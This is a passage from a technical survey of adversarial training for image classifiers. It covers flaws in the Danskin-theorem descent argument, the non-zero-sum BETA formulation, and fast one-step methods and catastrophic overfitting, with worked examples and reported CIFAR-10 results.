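Mądry and colleagues drew a corollary from the theorem. Take any worst attack $\bar\delta$ and let $h$ be the parameter gradient there. If $h$ is not zero, they claimed, then $-h$ is a descent direction, which means that a short enough step along it lowers the worst loss. Their proof applies the theorem to $h$ itself:

$$\phi'(\theta;h)\;\ge\; h\cdot h=\|h\|^2>0$$

This shows that the worst loss rises along $+h$. For a smooth function nothing more would be necessary, because the slope in the opposite direction is the same number with its sign reversed. A maximum can have kinks, however, and a directional derivative measures the slope on one side only. The function $|\theta|$ rises in both directions from zero. Applying the theorem to the step that training actually takes gives

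$$\phi'(\theta;-h)=-\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$$

The step lowers the worst loss if the gradient at every worst attack has a positive dot product with $h$, and raises it if even one of these dot products is negative.

Suppose there are two parameters and two possible attacks, with losses $a\cdot\theta$ and $b\cdot\theta$, where $a=(2,1)$ and $b=(-2,1)$. (The losses can be negative here, which changes nothing in the argument.) At $\theta=(0,0)$ both losses are zero, so both attacks are worst, and their gradients are $a$ and $b$. A step of size $\eta$ then has these effects:

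| Step | Loss under first attack | Loss under second attack | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\eta a$ | $-5\eta$ | $3\eta$ | $3\eta$ |
| $-\eta b$ | $3\eta$ | $-5\eta$ | $3\eta$ |
| $-\eta(0,1)$ | $-\eta$ | $-\eta$ | $-\eta$ |

Following either gradient raises the worst loss, however small the step. A direction that lowers it exists, but neither attack's gradient gives it.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published a counterexample to the corollary in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, six years after the corollary appeared. They concluded that updating with the gradient at an optimal adversarial example may increase the robust loss, whatever the learning rate. Volkan Cevher, one of the group, teaches a simpler case in *Mathematics of Data* (2023). The attacker chooses $\delta$ between −1 and 1 and the loss is $\theta\delta$, so the worst loss is $|\theta|$.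 At $\theta=0$ every $\delta$ is a maximizer, and an update based on $\delta=1$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameter to $-\eta$ and raises the worst loss to $\eta$. This case disproves the corollary, but it is less troubling than the case with $a$ and $b$ because $\theta=0$ is already the minimum. In the case with $a$ and $b$, a different step could have lowered the worst loss.

The corollary's reasoning is sound if the inner problem is a minimum. Stepping against the gradient at one minimizer lowers the loss on that input, and the minimum over all inputs can't be higher than that loss. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) studies a problem of this kind, in which an attacker can alter the input and poison the model in pursuit of the same goal, so both changes lower one loss. If the inner problem is a maximum, the same step can leave a different attack with the highest loss, so the maximum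 may not fall.

### How much the ties matter

Under the theorem's conditions, $\phi$ has a gradient at almost every $\theta$, and wherever it does, the loss has that same gradient at every worst attack, even when several attacks tie. The corollary would therefore almost always hold for parameters chosen at random.

But training, unlike a random choice of parameters, tends to produce near-ties, because it lowers the highest loss until another attack's loss is just as high. Near a tie, following the correct gradient lowers the worst loss only if the step is very short. At $\theta=(0.01,0)$ in the example above, the first attack alone gives the highest loss, 0.02, and $-a$ is a descent direction. A step along $-a$ lowers the worst loss only if the step size is below about 0.013, and a step size of 0.1 raises it to 0.28.

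The image experiments also suggest near-ties. Mądry and colleagues had found many separate maxima of almost equal height around each image. In slides for a later talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher likewise shows that attacks optimized from different starting points stay well apart while reaching similar losses. This doesn't prove that the attacks' parameter gradients conflict, since two very different perturbations may require much the same correction to the network. In a master's thesis, *Robust Optimization for Adversarial Deep Learning*, März (2023) examined the angles between parameter gradients on ImageNet and explained the success of adversarial training by treating it as a kind of data augmentation, without relying on the theorem's guarantees.

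A step in a bad direction may also do little harm if the loss is convex in the parameters for every fixed attack. The gradient at any worst attack is then a subgradient of $\phi$, which means it gives the slope of a plane that touches $\phi$ at the current parameters and lies on or below it everywhere. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses this convex version of the theorem, in which the subgradients are exactly the weighted averages of the gradients at the worst attacks. A step against a subgradient can raise the worst loss, but a short enough step always brings the parameters closer to any point where the worst loss is lower.

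In the example, a step of $-0.1a$ from $(0,0)$ leads to $(-0.2,-0.1)$ and raises the worst loss from 0 to 0.3. The second attack is now the only worst one, so the next step is $-0.1b$, which leads to $(0,-0.2)$, where the worst loss is −0.2. Together, the two steps move the parameters along $-(0,1)$, the good direction. Cevher remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. This kind of zigzag is a plausible partial explanation, but not an established one, because the loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters.

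### The corrected direction

Latorre and colleagues proposed computing a good direction at every step instead of waiting for successive errors to cancel. Their method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), runs several attacks on the same inputs and looks for the direction that minimizes the largest of the resulting slopes. For the gradients $a$ and $b$, it takes the shortest vector on the line segment between them, $(0,1)$, and steps in the opposite direction.

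A network's perturbation set may contain infinitely many maximizers, but DDi uses only those its searches find. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which discusses the method for text classifiers, describes it as approximating the steepest direction over the whole set from a finite sample. The sample has to include the attacks that determine that direction. If every search in the example returns the first attack, DDi steps along $-a$, just as PGD training does. DDi also requires more computation. Ten attacks of seven steps each, with one parameter gradient per attack, take about 80 gradient computations, compared with eight for a single attack.

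On CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. Latorre and colleagues obtained this result on networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, a setting their theory covers. Most image classifiers of the period used batch normalization and ReLU, an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. PGD training still did better on such networks, and Latorre and colleagues wrote that current theory could not explain why. Fabian Latorre's doctoral thesis, *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Latorre Gomez, 2023), describes DDi as the first theoretically correct descent method for adversarial training. The experiments suggest that the lack of such a method was not what limited robustness in ordinary networks.

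Cevher lists momentum, ReLU and batch normalization among the elements the theory does not cover. An optimizer with momentum follows a running average of recent gradients. If the worst attack alternates between the two in the example, that average is close to $(0,1)$, which DDi needs much more computation to find. Momentum may therefore supply some of the correction without extra computation, though this is a conjecture.

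### Kinks in the network

ReLU also violates the theorem's second condition, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that the jumps occur on a set of measure zero, so training would never encounter them. This argument works well for random points but is weaker for points that maximize the loss. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions within which the class scores are linear in the input. Cross-entropy is convex in those scores, and a convex function on a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner. So some worst attack always lies at a corner of one of these regions, and unless that point is also a corner of the perturbation set, it lies where a unit's slope jumps.

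PGD usually stops near a kink in the loss, and the gradient it returns depends on which side of the kink it stopped. Liang and colleagues use a more general version of Danskin's theorem that allows for kinks, based on Francis Clarke's directional derivative. This version requires at least one exactly optimal attack to guarantee a valid generalized gradient. They also give an example in which a suboptimal attack yields a gradient of zero, so training stops even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

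### Attacks that are nearly the worst

Suppose, then, that the search returns an attack $\hat\delta$ whose loss falls short of the maximum by at most $\tau$. If the loss is convex in $\theta$ for every fixed attack, a useful guarantee survives. Let $s=\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\hat\delta)$. For any other parameters $\theta'$,

$$\phi(\theta')\;\ge\; g(\theta',\hat\delta)\;\ge\; g(\theta,\hat\delta)+s\cdot(\theta'-\theta)\;\ge\;\phi(\theta)-\tau+s\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$$

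The first inequality holds because $\phi$ is the maximum, the second because of convexity, and the third because the shortfall is at most $\tau$. Textbooks call such an $s$ an ε-subgradient, where ε is the shortfall (written $\tau$ here because $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation size). Short steps against $s$ keep bringing the parameters closer to the optimum until the worst loss is within $\tau$ of its lowest value. An attack that is always within 0.05 of the maximum therefore lets training bring the worst loss to within about 0.05 of its lowest value. Logistic regression is convex in this way, but it doesn't need the guarantee because FGSM already finds the exact maximum.

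An attack can come close to the maximum loss and still give the wrong gradient. At $\theta=(0.01,0)$ in the two-attack example, the second attack's loss is only 0.04 below the first's, but its gradient is $b$ instead of $a$, and even the shortest step along $-b$ raises the worst loss.

To bound the error in the gradient itself, the inner problem needs to have a single, well-defined peak. Strong concavity with constant $\mu$ means that the loss curves downward everywhere in $\delta$ at a rate of at least $\mu$. An attack within $\tau$ of the maximum must then lie within $\sqrt{2\tau/\mu}$ of the worst attack. If the parameter gradient also changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of change in $\delta$, then

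$$\|\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\hat\delta)-\nabla\phi(\theta)\|\;\le\;\ell\sqrt{2\tau/\mu}$$

and the step is a descent direction as long as this error is smaller than the true gradient. The earlier function $\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$ has $\mu=\ell=1$. At $\theta=1$, an attack that stops at $\delta=0.8$ has a loss of 0.48 instead of 0.5, and its gradient is 0.8 instead of 1. The error of 0.2 is exactly what the formula allows for a shortfall of 0.02. Because of the square root, halving the error in the gradient requires a quarter of the shortfall.

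Deep networks generally satisfy neither convexity in the parameters nor strong concavity in the attack. In a ReLU network, cross-entropy is convex in the input within each region where the network is linear, whereas the second bound requires strong concavity. At a larger scale, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two of the maxima they found, which can't happen with a concave function. If the network is smooth, the loss can be made strongly concave in the attack by subtracting a large enough penalty on the size of the change to the input. Some methods with learned attackers use this idea.

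### A smaller attacker

Mądry and colleagues knew that PGD finds local maxima, so as a fallback they applied the theorem to a subset $\mathcal{S}'$ of the perturbation set in which the attack found is the true maximum. The update is then a descent direction for the worst loss over $\mathcal{S}'$. They argued that if the attack fools the network, the update lowers the loss on that adversarial example and so makes progress towards a robust model.

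Ties can arise in $\mathcal{S}'$ too, but a small enough subset avoids them. The smallest contains only the attack found, and the claim is then that a gradient step on the loss at one point lowers the loss there. This is true of any smooth loss and can be shown without a theorem about maxima, but it gives no information about the rest of $\mathcal{S}$. In the two-attack example, if $\mathcal{S}'$ contains only the first attack, the step $-\eta a$ lowers the worst loss over $\mathcal{S}'$ by $5\eta$ and raises the worst loss over $\mathcal{S}$ by $3\eta$.

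The subset also changes between updates because it depends on where the search ends. Steps that each lower the maximum over a different set need not lower the maximum over any fixed set. The same argument justifies each FGSM update if $\mathcal{S}'$ contains only the FGSM point, yet the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks had no accuracy under PGD. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect PGD training to work better than FGSM training, although it did.

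The case for PGD training is therefore empirical. Mądry and colleagues reported that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training, and the networks kept much of their accuracy under later, stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, the loss fell sharply each time they reduced the training step size. Either steps too long for a loss landscape full of near-ties or the ordinary noise of training on small batches would produce this pattern.

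### A higher loss without an error

Even with an exact maximizer and a correct descent direction, adversarial training would only lower the worst cross-entropy, whereas a defender wants fewer wrong answers. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that substituting cross-entropy for classification error works for the trainer but not for the attacker. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The trainer therefore limits the error by lowering the bound, but an attacker can raise the bound without causing a wrong answer.

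Their example has $K$ classes, the first of which is correct. With ten classes, suppose one change to the image gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The network still classifies the image correctly, with a cross-entropy of about 2.21. Another change gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, which makes the network wrong but gives a cross-entropy of only 0.71. An attacker maximizing cross-entropy chooses the first change and misses the error, as in the earlier example with three classes, but the gap in cross-entropy is much wider here. The largest possible gap grows with the number of classes, because a correct answer can have a probability just above $1/K$ and therefore a cross-entropy close to $\ln K$.

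If the worst cross-entropy on each example is known exactly, a low average limits the share of errors, because a misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69. In that case, Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that the usual formulation provides no guarantee of robustness. Once the average reaches 0.69, it no longer limits the share of errors, and the attacker's choice of objective matters.

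There is also a limit to how often an exact cross-entropy attack could miss an error. With ten classes, a correct class whose probability is below 0.1 can't be the most probable one. The attack can therefore fail only on images where the lowest probability it can give the correct class is between 0.1 and 0.5. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this range starts at 0.001. With two classes the problem disappears, because all the probability the correct class loses goes to the one wrong class.

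### Two objectives

Robey and colleagues give the two sides different goals. Let $f_\theta(x)_j$ be the logit for class $j$, the score that the network computes before it converts scores into probabilities. The attacker looks for the change and the wrong class that maximize the margin by which the wrong class leads, while the trainer minimizes cross-entropy at that change:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\big],\qquad (\delta^*,j^*)\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S},\;j\neq y}\; f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y$$

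If the largest margin is positive, the attacker has found an error, and if it is zero or negative, no allowed change causes one. In the ten-class example, the best margin is about −0.10 for the first change and 0.04 for the second, so this attacker picks the second. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker's gain is not the trainer's loss. The attack, called BETA ("best targeted attack"), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the change with the largest margin.

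They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$ and tested it with FGSM, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, BETA, and APGD, a version of PGD with automatic step sizes. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of these five attacks, which is the tightest upper bound the attacks provide on true robust accuracy. TRADES and MART are variants of PGD training. The best checkpoint is the saved version of the network that did best on held-out data.

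| Training method | Unchanged images, best checkpoint | Lowest under attack, best checkpoint | Lowest under attack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64 | 43.34 | 40.97 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80 | 44.81 | 41.12 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

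The clearest gain is in the last column. With PGD training, test accuracy under attack peaks after the first reduction in learning rate and then declines, which is called robust overfitting. BETA training shows almost no decline. But if the trainer keeps the best checkpoint, the methods are close, and MART does slightly better than BETA at the same number of steps.

Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to giving the attacker the wrong objective. Their comparison of BETA and PGD training does not isolate that cause, because BETA also searches much more. With nine wrong classes and ten steps per class, BETA computes 90 attack gradients per image, while PGD computes ten. A fairer control would give PGD nine restarts with cross-entropy. On the best PGD-trained checkpoint, accuracy is 46.74 percent under ten-step PGD and 43.64 percent under ten-step BETA, but part of that gap may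 also come from running nine searches instead of one. On ImageNet, a full BETA attack would need 999 searches per image.

BETA is nearly as strong a test of robustness as AutoAttack. With 30 steps and no restarts, it left the accuracies of nine leading CIFAR-10 models only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. But a targeted version of APGD, already one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine models with the same number of steps. These results are better evidence for targeting particular wrong classes than for BETA itself.

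The theory of surrogate losses is unsettled too. A surrogate is calibrated if minimizing it also minimizes the classification error. Robey and colleagues report that two groups claimed no convex surrogate is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack, and that a third group disputed this. They leave an analysis of BETA's calibration to future work.

The inner search is no easier in BETA, because the margin of a deep network is not concave in the input either, and the search can still miss the worst change. BETA also breaks Danskin's theorem, which depends on the attacker maximizing the same loss that the trainer differentiates. In the min-max problem this holds, so when the worst attack shifts with the weights, the shift has no first-order effect on the worst loss. A BETA attacker maximizes something else, so the shift can change the trainer's loss at first order, and the update misses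 this effect because it holds the attack fixed. If the attacker's best change were always $\delta=\theta$ and the trainer's loss were $\delta^2$, the update would compute a slope of 0 where the true slope is $2\theta$.

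## Cheap one-step training and catastrophic overfitting in image models, 2019 to 2026

PGD training with $K$ attack steps takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, because each attack step, like the parameter update, requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) put the training time for Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network at about four days on one graphics processor. Two groups that trained on ImageNet with multi-step attacks had used 53 and 128 processors. From 2019 on, researchers looked for ways to get similar robustness from one attack gradient per update. They had some success but also found that a network trained this way can lose all its robustness to multi-step attacks within one epoch (one pass through the training data).

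### Free training

A backward pass computes gradients layer by layer from the network's output towards its input. Ordinary training stops at the first layer's parameters, but continuing to the image gives the gradient with respect to the image for almost no extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues used both gradients from the same pass, simultaneously moving the parameters against their gradient and the perturbation by $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the image gradient.

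This gives the attack only one step per pass, so they trained on each batch of images $m$ times in a row to let the perturbation build up, and divided the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the number of updates constant. The attack on each new batch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous one, even though the images are different.

With $m=8$, free training produced a network that classified 85.96 percent of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly and 46.33 percent under a 20-step attack with ten restarts. Training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for an ordinary network. PGD training with 7 steps took 5,418 minutes and reached 87.25 and 45.53 percent, respectively. On ImageNet, at $\varepsilon=2$ on the 0 to 255 scale, free training reached about 43 percent under attack in less than 50 hours on four processors. At $\varepsilon=4$, it fell behind two-step PGD training, reaching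 31.8 percent compared with 36.3 percent, but PGD training took about three and a half times as long.

### FGSM from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, doubted that a perturbation left over from other images could be a good starting point. They guessed that it helped only because the attack no longer started at the image itself. They therefore drew a random starting point $\eta$, with each coordinate uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and took one sign step from there:

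$$\delta=\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\eta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

Each update needs two backward passes, one for the attack and one for the parameters. They also adopted two general techniques for fast training: a learning rate that rises and then falls over the run, and lower-precision arithmetic. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, at $\varepsilon=8/255$. All results use both techniques.

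| Training method | Unchanged images | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image itself | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 78.38 | 46.18 | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

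Wong and colleagues called random-start FGSM as effective as PGD training. It matched the 45.8 percent accuracy under attack that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD, but PGD training on the new schedule scored 4.6 points higher than the best one-step network. The schedule also accounts for much of the speedup. When each method stopped as soon as it reached 45 percent accuracy under attack, FGSM took 6.3 minutes and PGD took 17.5, less than three times as long.

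Formal verification confirmed that the robustness was real for small MNIST networks, where a solver can compute the exact share of digits that stay correctly classified under every allowed change. For networks trained at $\varepsilon=0.3$ and verified at 0.1, the share was 96.8 percent after FGSM training and 96.7 percent after PGD training. A one-step search can therefore be good enough for training, at least on an easy dataset.

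Tramèr and colleagues had tried a random step in 2017 and failed. Their random step moved every pixel by exactly half of $\varepsilon$, and the gradient step after it was the same size, so each pixel ended up changed by $-\varepsilon$, 0 or $+\varepsilon$. Wong and colleagues ran that version ten times on MNIST and got an average accuracy of 34.6 percent under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Their own version got 86.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The wide spread suggests that some runs of the older version failed completely and others did not.

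### Collapse within an epoch

The zeros in the table come from networks that had been robust earlier in training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks a ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$. For more than twenty epochs, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 percent to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 percent. Wong and colleagues had named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

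Catastrophic overfitting is sudden, unlike robust overfitting, and accuracy under PGD drops to zero even on the training images. Preventing catastrophic overfitting does not prevent robust overfitting. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a stabilized network for longer, its test robustness still declined slightly.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training and saved the network at least every 100 batches. The collapse in robustness took about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 percent, while accuracy on unchanged images rose from 73 to 80 percent. The rise makes sense if the FGSM examples had become nearly harmless, because the network would then in effect have been training on unchanged images. About 16 percent of the initially robust images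 became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image, and those the network had classified by a narrow margin tended to become vulnerable earlier.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the input is a single number, which the attacker may raise by any amount $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is $4\delta(1-\delta)$. The loss rises from 0 at $\delta=0$ to its maximum of 1 at $\delta=1/2$, then falls back to 0 at $\delta=1$. The slope at $\delta=0$ is positive, so FGSM takes the longest allowed step, to $\delta=1$, where the loss is 0. The step overshoots the maximum even though the gradient points toward it, unlike in the earlier example of gradient masking, where a small dip turned the gradient the wrong way.

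FGSM training can produce such a curve. Let the loss start as the straight line $\delta$, for which FGSM finds the exact maximum, 1, at the border. Training evaluates the loss only at the border. One change in the parameters might flatten the whole line to 0, and another might bend it into $4\delta(1-\delta)$. Both lower the training loss from 1 to 0, but the bent curve still has a maximum of 1, which PGD with steps of 0.25 would reach in two steps. The curve is also hard to repair, because a smooth loss that can't be negative has a parameter gradient of zero wherever it equals zero, so training at the border provides no gradient to repair it.

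Real networks resemble this example after the collapse. Wong and colleagues found that PGD changes many pixels by intermediate amounts when it attacks a collapsed network, whereas most changes are near the limit on a healthy one. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths. Its accuracy was low at 2/255 and unexpectedly high at 6/255, although both steps follow the same direction. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network resists perturbations of only some sizes.

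The bend can also show up as attacks that lower the loss. The attacker may always choose $\delta=0$, so the maximum loss can never be lower than the loss on the unchanged image, and an attack that lowers the loss is worse than no attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* calls the resulting images abnormal adversarial examples and links them closely to the onset of collapse. Training on them bends the decision boundary further, which creates more of them, and a penalty that suppresses them can prevent the collapse. They also help explain how accuracy under FGSM can exceed accuracy on unchanged images.

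### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Without one, FGSM changes nearly every pixel by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, a corner of the perturbation set, so the network never trains on intermediate changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running ten-step PGD and then moving each result to a corner. Training on these corners gave 50.64 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48 percent for ordinary PGD examples. Training therefore doesn't require intermediate changes if the search finds the right corner.

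They proposed instead that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. After the clipping, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2-\tfrac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

With the recommended step of $1.25\varepsilon$, this comes to about $0.89\varepsilon$, or 7/255 when $\varepsilon=8/255$. A shorter step stays closer to the region where the linear approximation holds. If the length is what matters, plain FGSM without the random start should do just as well with a step of 7/255. With early stopping it did, reaching 45.35 percent, compared with 45.60 percent with the random start and 36.35 percent for plain FGSM with a step of 8/255.

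In either case, a random start has limited benefit. In their experiments, it raised the largest workable $\varepsilon$ from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under attack was zero. The threshold also depends on details of the training setup. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports that random-start FGSM failed on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Wong and colleagues had succeeded.

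de Jorge and colleagues then showed that length can't be the whole explanation. Their method, N-FGSM, adds noise of up to $2\varepsilon$ per pixel to the image, takes a full FGSM step of size $\varepsilon$ from there, and does not clip the result back into the perturbation set. If the noise and the step are independent, the root-mean-square change is about $1.5\varepsilon$, far more than with a random start, and the gradient step is as long as in plain FGSM. Yet N-FGSM avoided the collapse even at large $\varepsilon$. They treat the noise as data augmentation, a random alteration of the image that comes before the attack. Clipping would cancel part of the FGSM step and leave a perturbation closer to pure noise.

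### Keeping the loss close to linear

Curvature in the loss may explain the effects of both short steps and strong noise. FGSM finds the exact maximum when the gradient is the same throughout the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how closely this condition holds using gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. During the collapse, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

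A drop at the same moment could be a symptom, so they also intervened. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty on low alignment to the training loss:

$$\Omega=\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

With the GradAlign penalty, FGSM training did not collapse on CIFAR-10 at any tested $\varepsilon$, up to 32/255. This is good evidence that the collapse requires the loss to become nonlinear, though it doesn't explain why training makes it nonlinear. Training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone, because it has to differentiate a gradient.

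N-FGSM matches or exceeds GradAlign's robustness with a third of the compute, and de Jorge and colleagues found that both methods leave the loss surface similarly undistorted. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, arrived at noise by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned the network's logits instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. They could then drop the alignment and keep only the noise. Adding noise and aligning gradients therefore both look like ways of keeping the loss surface smooth.

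SORA, by Teymourian and colleagues, instead fits the step size to the curvature. In the one-dimensional example, the slope is 4 at the start of the FGSM step and −4 at the end, a ratio of $v=-1$. If the slope changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero after a fraction $1/(1-v)$ of the step, which here is one half, where the loss is highest. SORA uses this formula with a running average of $v$ over batches to set a maximum step size, then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and that maximum. Like free training, it takes the slope at the end of the step from the backward pass that updates the parameters, so measuring it adds almost no computation. In the example, SORA gives an average loss of 0.67 at the attacked points, compared with 0 for FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues report that it consistently prevented collapse across datasets and architectures with one set of hyperparameters.

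PertAlign, the cosine between the same two gradients, also gives early warning of catastrophic overfitting. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

### The shape of the perturbation set

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, start from the observation that one-step training collapses mostly under the $\ell_\infty$ limit and not under the $\ell_2$ limit, which bounds the Euclidean length of the whole change. They use the $\ell_p$ norms that lie between the two. For a gradient $g$ and $1/p+1/q=1$, the one-step attack changes coordinate $i$ by

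$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}$$

At $p=2$, the perturbation follows the gradient, so pixels with small slopes hardly change. As $p$ grows, the perturbation approaches that of FGSM, which changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ however small its slope.

One hypothesis is that collapse occurs when a few pixels account for most of the gradient but the attack changes every pixel by the same amount. The participation ratio, $(\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2)^2$, adapted from physics, measures this concentration. It equals 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero gradient, and the number of pixels if the gradient has the same magnitude at every pixel. A method based on this hypothesis lowers the attack's norm exponent $p$ when the gradient is concentrated, and its reported robustness is competitive without added noise or a separate penalty.

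However, the comparison that motivates the method mixes two factors, concentration and length. The $\ell_2$ runs allowed a total length of 32/255, while an FGSM change of 8/255 in all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 443/255, nearly fourteen times as much. At a fixed $\varepsilon$, a lower $p$ also shortens the longest allowed change. In the experiments with fixed norms, $p$ values of 32 and above only delayed the collapse, while low values prevented it with some loss of robustness. Reducing perturbation size alone would have a similar effect, so these runs don't separate concentration from length. Results with N-FGSM suggest that large perturbations can be safe, but they don't test the role of concentration.

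### Filters and triggers

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the nonlinearity of the loss to a single filter in a small network, with one convolutional layer and four filters, that also showed catastrophic overfitting. The filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, and its weights had grown far larger than those of the other three. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify such filters in deep networks.

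Zhao, Zhang and colleagues propose a broader version of this idea in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026). In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern called a trigger in the training data, and the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever the trigger is present. Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain weak triggers, patterns characteristic of each class, and that the collapsed network recognizes them through a separate pathway. Their account resembles label leaking, in which a network infers the correct label from the attack pattern, and adds a claim about where in the network this happens.

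Their most direct test penalizes perturbations that resemble the running average for their class. At $\varepsilon=16/255$, random-start FGSM training without the penalty ended with 76.62 percent accuracy under FGSM and zero under ten-step PGD. With the penalty, the figures were 44.15 and 33.99 percent, so the collapse did not occur. (AutoAttack lowered the second network's accuracy to 14.76 percent, so ten-step PGD still overstates its robustness.)

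Zhao and colleagues also found that perturbations for different classes had clearly different distributions before the collapse, but that these overlapped completely afterwards. They take this as a sign that a new pathway dominates the input gradients, but one would expect class-specific triggers to keep the classes apart. Their remedies also give mixed support for their explanation. Training a collapsed network on unchanged images for a while restored some robustness, but the collapse came back. A penalty on weights far from their layer's average kept training stable, which is consistent with the oversized filter in the small network.

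### Drift in the weights

Pan asked why training does not return to the robust network it had a few hundred batches earlier. Along with the current weights, Pan saved their exponential moving average, a running average in which recent weights count most. Through the collapse, the averaged network kept 44 to 46 percent accuracy under ten-step PGD. (Both networks needed fresh batch-normalization statistics before testing, and without that correction the effect disappeared.)

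Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5 percent of its level along each line, but on the lines that ended at collapsed weights, 69 to 77 percent of the robustness disappeared. Because the training loss barely changes in this direction, it does almost nothing to push the weights back. This is the one-dimensional example viewed in terms of the parameters, where the flat and bent curves have the same loss at the border.

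Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average whenever accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD drops by more than a threshold. It is part of a method that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on unchanged and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, this method collapsed in half of its runs without resets but in none of four runs with them, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45 percent with resets. The reset fails for plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifts too. The drift analysis comes from plain FGSM training, so the reset's success on another method supports the general explanation only indirectly.

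### Which explanations conflict

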